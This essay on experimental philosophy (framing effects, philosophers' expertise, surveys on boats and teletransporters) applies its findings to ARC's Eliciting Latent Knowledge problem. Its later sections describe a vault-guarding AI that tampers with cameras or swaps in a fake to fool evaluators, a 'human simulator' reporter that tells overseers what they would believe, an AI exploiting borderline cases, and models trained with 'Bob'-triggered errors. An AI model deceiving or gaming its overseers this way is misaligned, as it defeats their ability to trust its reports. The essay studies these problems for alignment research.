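People may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The two descriptions would then differ, and it would make sense to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because participants who already knew about framing effects, and so presumably understood that the numbers were exact, were as susceptible to the framing as everyone else. So were philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the study.

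Philosophers do unusually well on tests in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and philosophy graduate students have outperformed other groups at evaluating evidence and arguments, but these skills don't seem to protect them here. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich also found that changing whether the person acting in a story was "you" or somebody else affected philosophers about as much as it affected laypeople, though in the opposite direction. The philosophers' judgments therefore differed from laypeople's, as the defense requires, but were no more stable.

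But nearly all of this evidence concerns moral judgments, and none of these studies asked experts whether an altered raccoon is a skunk. The few studies of other judgments don't come much closer to classification. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that experts' judgments about free will varied with their personality. Machery (2012) found that experts' judgments about what words refer to varied with their field. The graduate students whose answers about modified salmon changed with the setting were highly educated, but they weren't experts on fish or concepts.

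### What do philosophers say about the teletransporter?

The PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers includes a question about Parfit's teletransporter. The question specifies that the traveller's new body is made of new matter, and asks whether the result is survival or death. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, 23% of those invited. The previous survey, in 2009, covered fewer departments, so not all the answers from the two years can be compared directly, but the figures in the later rows of the table are comparable.

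| Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered in 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Comparable departments, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| People who took both surveys, 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| People who took both surveys, 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

(In the last four rows, "other" includes people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.)

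Philosophers were divided on the question when surveyed in 2009 and again in 2020. Those who took both surveys had eleven more years to think about it, and their answers moved slightly closer to an even split. Some of them may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which the totals would not show.

Laypeople may agree more than philosophers about this case. When Weaver and Turri told people that a single figure had stepped out on Venus, 86% accepted that it was Derek. But their story had him hugging his wife on arrival and didn't mention new matter, and they didn't offer "death" as an answer. Giving both groups the same story would show whether philosophers are really more divided or only answered a harder question.

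Specialists don't seem to have reached a consensus either. The survey lists the strongest correlations between philosophers' fields and their opinions, some as weak as 0.13. The list includes no correlation between the teletransporter question and either metaphysics or philosophy of mind, the fields most concerned with personal identity. Any tendency for these specialists to favor one answer must therefore be weak.

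A consensus among specialists would also need careful interpretation. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments might have convinced them, but religious people may also be more likely to choose that field.

Philosophers' answers about the teletransporter do look steadier than their answers about the trolley. The survey randomized the order of its questions, and it made no detectable difference whether philosophers saw the teletransporter before or after a general question about personal identity. Order did matter for the trolley. Of those who chose an answer, about 89% would divert it if they saw that question first, but only 78% would if they had already seen the footbridge. (One of the survey's tables has these figures the other way round, but its text and a more detailed table show that this is a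 mistake.)

The answers also form a coherent pattern. When asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 27.5% of the philosophers considered it survival and 54.2% considered it death. Those who thought the teletransporter preserved the traveller tended to think that the emulation preserved the person too, with a correlation of 0.65. We would expect this if they were applying different but settled views about what a person is. According to the expertise defense, philosophers' judgments should be steady and should agree, but in this case they seem to be steady while still disagreeing.

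### Does it help to think harder?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of reflection by telling half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, then making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley story, compared with 49 seconds for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% did, compared with 54%), so reflection changed some answers. But it didn't make people less sensitive to order or framing.

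Kneer and colleagues asked instead whether reflection moves laypeople towards the answers philosophers prefer. They chose four cases on which philosophers largely agree and laypeople don't.

| Story | What most philosophers think |
|---|---|
| Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago | She doesn't know what time it is |
| Kate has studied for an exam, but goes blank and gives the right date without much conviction | She can't know the date unless she believes it |
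| A studio boss approves a policy for profit, not caring that it will make the films better, or worse | Whether he knows about the effect doesn't depend on whether it is good |
| John has heard only that Gödel proved a theorem, but Gödel stole the proof | "Gödel" refers to the thief, not to the man who found the proof |

The researchers tried four ways to make people think harder. Some participants had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering, and others solved a math puzzle first. A third group knew in advance that they would have to explain their answer in detail. A fourth expected double pay for the "right" answer, although they all received the extra money. Control groups just read the story and answered.

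Across five experiments with about 1,800 people, reflection hardly changed people's answers. The researchers compared the reflective groups with the control groups 18 times and report differences in only two comparisons, both from their second experiment about the clock. In both, the reflective group was further from the philosophers' answer than the control group. Taken separately, only the effect of extra pay was statistically significant, and results from the first experiment had weakly suggested the opposite effect. With 18 comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance. People who chose to take longer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, didn't answer reliably differently either.

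Many of the groups were small, so the experiments could have missed small effects. But a small effect wouldn't close the largest gaps. Among participants who weren't encouraged to reflect, more than 80% of those asked whether Kate knew the date said she did, while only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it said she did.

Reflection corrects mistakes in other research but not here. Kneer and colleagues suggest that it works when people can recognize their first answer as wrong. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who checks will see that the total would then be $1.20. Someone who thinks Wanda knows the time has nothing comparable to check, so more thought may only supply better reasons for the same answer.

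Kauppinen would say that none of this is the right kind of reflection. He thinks philosophers have to talk with people, vary the examples, draw out the implications of people's answers, and offer different interpretations of the question. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this kind of conversation, but they object that philosophers don't usually reach their own verdicts that way, and that defenders of reflection can't define it as whatever would remove the errors.

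The objection is fair, but conversation might still make a difference. The contrast between Keil's free-ranging interviews and Asplin's fixed script comes closest to a test, but it can't show whether Keil's questions made children think harder or led them to an answer. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers who hold opposite views about the raccoon. If people agreed with each other whichever interviewer they had, that would be good evidence that conversation had revealed something about their concept, whereas if they tended to adopt their interviewer's view, that would be evidence of persuasion.

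### Reflective people and the two boats

The survey about the rowboat Drifter, which bears more directly on identity than the clock and trolley cases, also measured reflection. Rose and colleagues gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three problems that, like the one about the bat and the ball, have a tempting wrong answer. The table shows how many people at each score thought the repaired boat was the original.

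| Problems solved correctly | Chose the repaired boat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 58% |

People with higher scores disagreed with each other more. Two people who solved none of the problems would choose the same boat about 64% of the time, compared with about 51% for two people who solved all three, which is close to chance. The link between test scores and answers remained after the researchers accounted for location, age, gender and several personality traits. Rose and colleagues suggest that reflection may make us doubt our first reaction without leading us to a clear answer.

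That explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't make anyone reflect. The test also measures mathematical ability, and people who do well on it may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record. Scores on a separate questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking didn't predict their choice of boat. Perhaps the choice depends on how good people are at noticing an alternative answer rather than on how much they enjoy thinking.

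It is also unclear whether reflective people feel torn or just disagree with each other more. Dranseika's version of the story, which lets people answer "both", could help tell which. If reflective people chose "both" more often than others did, that would suggest they noticed the conflict between the planks and the boat's history. Otherwise, they may just weigh the two criteria differently.

If more thought about a case doesn't resolve it, researchers can study where each answer comes from. Knobe describes this approach in the debate over free will. Someone drawn to both answers could discount one after learning that its appeal comes from a confusion. But psychologists disagree about which side is confused. Rose's case for ignoring ordinary judgments about persistence faces a similar dispute.

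### What would an expert have to know?

A chemist, a philosopher and a judge might each claim to be the expert on whether a liquid is water. The chemist can find out what the liquid contains, but a story like Twin Earth already states that, so a test won't help someone who still feels drawn to both answers.

Philosophers claim a different skill, that of applying the concept correctly once all the facts are known. There is little evidence that they have this skill in the form the expertise defense needs. Their verdicts on moral cases shift with order and framing about as much as other people's, and they disagree with each other about the teletransporter. Few studies have tested whether they are better than laypeople at deciding what counts as water or a skunk.

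Philosophers may still be better at working out what follows from an answer. They can point out, for example, that anyone who says Derek became both travellers has to accept that the two men are one person. This can show that a set of answers is inconsistent, but people usually still have to decide which answer to give up.

A judge ruling on what to call a liquid may know no more than anyone else about the liquid or the word, but has the authority to decide how a particular law will treat it. That authority can end a practical dispute even when the concept doesn't settle the case. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables for import duties, which meant importers had to pay but gave botanists no reason to stop calling tomatoes fruit.

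## Can "what a human would say" serve as the correct answer for an AI?

An AI system can't settle a question about the world by ruling on it, as a judge can, so the people who train it need some other standard of correctness. The simplest proposal is that an answer is correct if a human would give it. But humans may be mistaken about the facts, and the experiments on altered animals and rebuilt boats show that they may disagree even when they know all the facts.

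### A diamond that only looks safe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They are mainly concerned with mistakes about the facts. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the AI chooses its plan accordingly. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could produce footage that looks just as good.

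To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Getting the reporter to answer truthfully is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Translating the predictor's concepts into a person's is difficult because the predictor may represent the world in unfamiliar terms. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might only represent what is at each point in space. In that case the translation is fairly easy, because we can find the points the diamond occupies and see which of the person's options they match. But the predictor's concepts could be much stranger, and then nobody knows how to specify the translation.

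If the researchers train the reporter on simple cases, in which people can see what happened, two very different reporters would do equally well. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading.

| What happens in the vault | Human simulator: is the diamond still there? | Direct translator: is the diamond still there? |
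|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No |
| Someone slowly replaces every atom | Yes | Unclear |

One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it with a hacker's help. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters that respond to the difference.

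A human simulator gives the answer a human would give, and in the third row that answer is false. The proposal can still work if "a human" means someone who understands what happened, since that person would say the diamond is gone. The last row is harder, because a person could know everything about the atoms and still not know what to say.

### Questions without a clear human answer

Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside. They reject a training method only if it could lead to an unambiguously wrong answer. To them, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a central example of robbery, while slowly replacing its atoms over many years is a non-central one. They call this limited problem "narrow" elicitation and say that, for their safety plan, "we don't need our AIs to give correct answers in ambiguous cases."

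They also suggest that when a question has no clear answer, a related question often does. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. It may be ambiguous whether it is the same chair, but it would be clearly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may not know whether to call it a real strawberry, but they can ask whether it grew on a plant. In both cases, the useful question is how the object came to look the way it does.

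In another of their examples, the AI explains flu by viruses, while the people in charge of it mistakenly attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the outbreaks that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had chosen the victims from the guest list, they would want the AI to say that miasma wasn't the cause.

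This resembles Putnam's view of the robot cats. Ordinary people don't consistently share that view, so they might also disagree about whether "miasma" can refer to a virus. Christiano and colleagues expect the boundaries to be fuzzy here and wouldn't reject a training method over this case.

### Whose answer, and after how much thought?

Suppose technicians replace the atoms of the diamond in the vault one by one, and reassemble the old atoms into a second diamond in a workshop. The owner asks the AI, "Which of these is my original diamond?" Christiano and colleagues mention the slow replacement, and the second diamond is based on Hobbes's addition to the ship of Theseus. The experiments used boats and rocks, so applying their results to a diamond is an inference.

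If the correct answer is whatever one person says, it depends on which person is asked. In the boat survey, 64% of people chose the repaired boat, so two randomly chosen people would agree only about 54% of the time. The diamond might divide people even more evenly, because the average rating in the equivalent story about a rock was near the midpoint. Confidence wouldn't help choose between the answers, since people on both sides of the boat question were about equally sure.

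The majority's answer doesn't depend on any one person, but it can change. Most Italians chose the repaired boat, while most of the Nasa people in Colombia chose the reassembled one. A shorter version of the story reversed the majority among English speakers, and "both" was the most popular answer whenever it was offered. The AI would therefore need a rule about which population to ask, how to describe the case and which answers to allow.

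An informed person would at least know that someone had replaced the atoms, which a person watching the footage would not. But the participants in the boat survey already had this kind of information, and they still disagreed. Information would correct the false belief that nothing had happened to the diamond, but it would not settle which diamond is the original.

The owner could ask an expert instead, but an expert may not be able to say which stone is the original. A chemist could confirm that both are diamonds, and people often defer to chemists on what a substance is. Chemical tests wouldn't identify the original, though, because the story already says where all the atoms went. Philosophers have studied such questions, but they are split over whether a teletransporter's passenger survives. A judge could decide who owns each stone, but the ruling would create the answer, so the AI couldn't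 have discovered it beforehand.

The last possibility is to treat the answer people would give after reflection as correct. In the boat survey, people who did better on the test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided, and encouraging people to reflect on other puzzling cases hardly changed their answers. Long conversations with a skilled questioner might do more, but nobody has shown that they would lead people to the same answer about the diamond.

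All five readings work when the diamond is plainly in the vault and nobody has touched it. If a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake, the answer has to come from someone who knows about the swap. For the atom-by-atom case, the experiments give no reason to expect a stable answer from any of the five.

### Training on answers that people disagree about

Such cases could also do harm if they got into the training data. Suppose that 64% of labellers choose the diamond in the vault. A reporter that always gives the same answer will contradict at least 36% of the labels. A reporter that predicts each labeller's answer, perhaps from where the person lives, could contradict fewer. Training would then favour predicting the labellers over describing the diamonds.

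Christiano and colleagues warn that any arbitrariness in human answers gives the human simulator an advantage over an honest reporter. They propose generating a second answer to each question and penalizing the reporter only if its own answer is unambiguously worse. For the two diamonds, neither answer should count as unambiguously worse, so the reporter should receive no penalty whichever it gives.

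This remedy depends on people recognizing ambiguous cases. A single judge might confidently penalize an answer that a third of people would give. It would be safer to ask several people and drop the question if they disagree, even if each is sure.

Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all humans have the same model of the world. They suggest that when people understand different things, each person could label the cases they understand. That works if one labeller knows about cameras and another about locks. But the two sides of the boat dispute had read the same story, so neither could be chosen to label the case as the one who understood it.

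They also propose training an AI critic to point out how a confident judgment might be mistaken. For the two diamonds, the critic could remind a labeller who chose the stone in the vault that the old atoms are in the workshop. If the labeller then became unsure, the question would be excluded from the training data. The popularity of "both" suggests many people would see the point, though the experiments on reflection suggest others would keep their first answer.

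Disagreement can also be a reason to consult a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, tested this idea on decisions about whether to remove hateful posts. They had one language model judge posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared the decisions and the reasons for them. If the reasons were similar but the decisions differed, the system would by default pass the post to a human.

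On 600 posts, these cases had the highest average disagreement among human raters, as Wawer and Chudziak had predicted. But people strongly disagreed about only about 40% of the posts the method flagged, compared with 33% of posts flagged at random. The five perspectives came from a single model, which may have made them a poor substitute for five different people.

### How well do language models predict human judgments?

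An AI could report how people's answers are distributed instead of choosing one person's answer. For example, it could say that about two-thirds of people would pick the diamond in the vault. To do this without a survey each time, it would have to predict both what people usually say and how much they disagree.

Language models can seem better at predicting what people would say than they are. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour and made small changes to the wording that greatly changed the meaning. For example, a man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). One of the models, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama trained on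 about ten million human answers from psychology experiments.

| | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people's ratings, original wording | Correlation with people's ratings, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went only from −3.90 to −3.82. People were right to respond, because the facts of the story had changed, not just the framing. The near-perfect correlations for the original wording were therefore a poor guide to how the models would handle a slightly different story.

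Some of the new sentences were very odd, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a model might treat them as errors even though the instructions said they weren't. All four models are also far behind today's best. A larger comparison, Wu, Wang and colleagues' *CogGym* (2026), tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. Larger and newer models generally matched people better. On experiments presented as text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas one half of the human participants could predict the other half at 93%. The experiments covered many topics, so these figures may not hold for questions about identity.

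Models do worse when the aim is to reproduce disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to one question varied little, so they asked the models to state a distribution of answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compared models with people on consumer surveys, also found that models tended to reproduce the typical answer but not the variation around it. A model that always names the diamond in the vault might match the majority, but it would make divided opinion look like agreement.

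A model's answers can vary more or less than people's do. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model. Changing the order of the options also affected models by different amounts and in different directions, so researchers can't assume that presentation will sway a model the way it sways people.

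*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 open models with classic human data on everyday categories, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. It examined the models' internal representations of words rather than their answers. The representations grouped items into roughly the same categories as people do, but for most models they correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with people's ratings of how typical each item is. People disagree mostly about items of middling typicality, so a model could categorize typical items correctly and still be poor at predicting how people judge borderline ones.

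A model that gives the same verdicts as people may still interpret the case differently. Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment nobody received. In an earlier study, five models had ranked the doctor's moral character much as people did but attributed kinder motives to him. Wu and Shi found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale, and rated his eagerness to harm his colleague lower.

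Wu and Shi also examined the internal activity of another model, Gemma 4 12B. They trained a probe, a simple statistical test, to detect each motive in that activity, and put its readings on the same scale as the model's ratings. On this scale, 0 corresponds to texts that state the opposite motive and 1 to texts that state the motive outright. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, concern for others scored 0.05 on the probe but 0.79 in the model's rating. For self-interest and intent to harm, the probe's score and the model's rating didn't reliably differ.

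This resembles the gap that Christiano and colleagues worry about, since the model's answer didn't match what the probe found inside it. Probes can sometimes recover a better answer than the model gives. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, for example, describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still found the correct answer inside them. But the researchers could check the probes against known answers, and "Which is the original diamond?" has no known answer.

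Better prediction of human judgments would make it easier to report accurately how those judgments split. It wouldn't solve the problem of the fake, because a system that perfectly predicts what a deceived person will say is a perfect human simulator.

### Do the hard cases matter in practice?

The best defence of using human answers is that most practical questions are unlike the puzzle of the two diamonds. The owner of a vault mostly wants to know about thieves, fakes and broken cameras, and an informed person can answer those questions without a theory of identity. Christiano and colleagues argue similarly that if an AI keeps people safe, those people can work out the harder questions later, and that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

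The experiments partly support this defence. People largely agree that an animal in a costume hasn't changed species and that a coffeepot rebuilt as a birdfeeder is now a birdfeeder. Even for the two diamonds, they would presumably agree that there are two stones, both diamonds, and that someone has replaced every atom in the one in the vault. An AI that reported these facts would tell the owner nearly everything worth knowing, even without saying which stone is the original.

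Still, borderline cases aren't always obvious. People disagree about whether even an intact parachute is a vehicle. Words that matter for safety, such as "healthy" or "harm", may also have many borderline cases.

An AI that searches through many plans may also find borderline cases more often than they would arise by chance. If people penalize only unambiguous theft, the AI could have an incentive to take the original atoms by slowly replacing them. Treating ambiguity as a warning sign would help, but only if the reporter flags the case as ambiguous instead of choosing an answer.

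Ambiguity can also arise when nothing has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues say an AI should reveal whether tiny computers are controlling someone's neurons, since the person might look normal while something else controlled their behaviour. But a patient with a brain disease might one day ask doctors to replace failing neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time. Philosophers already disagree about whether anyone could survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. If the patient asked an AI "Will I survive?", it could describe the operation accurately and report that people disagree, but the patient would still have to decide.
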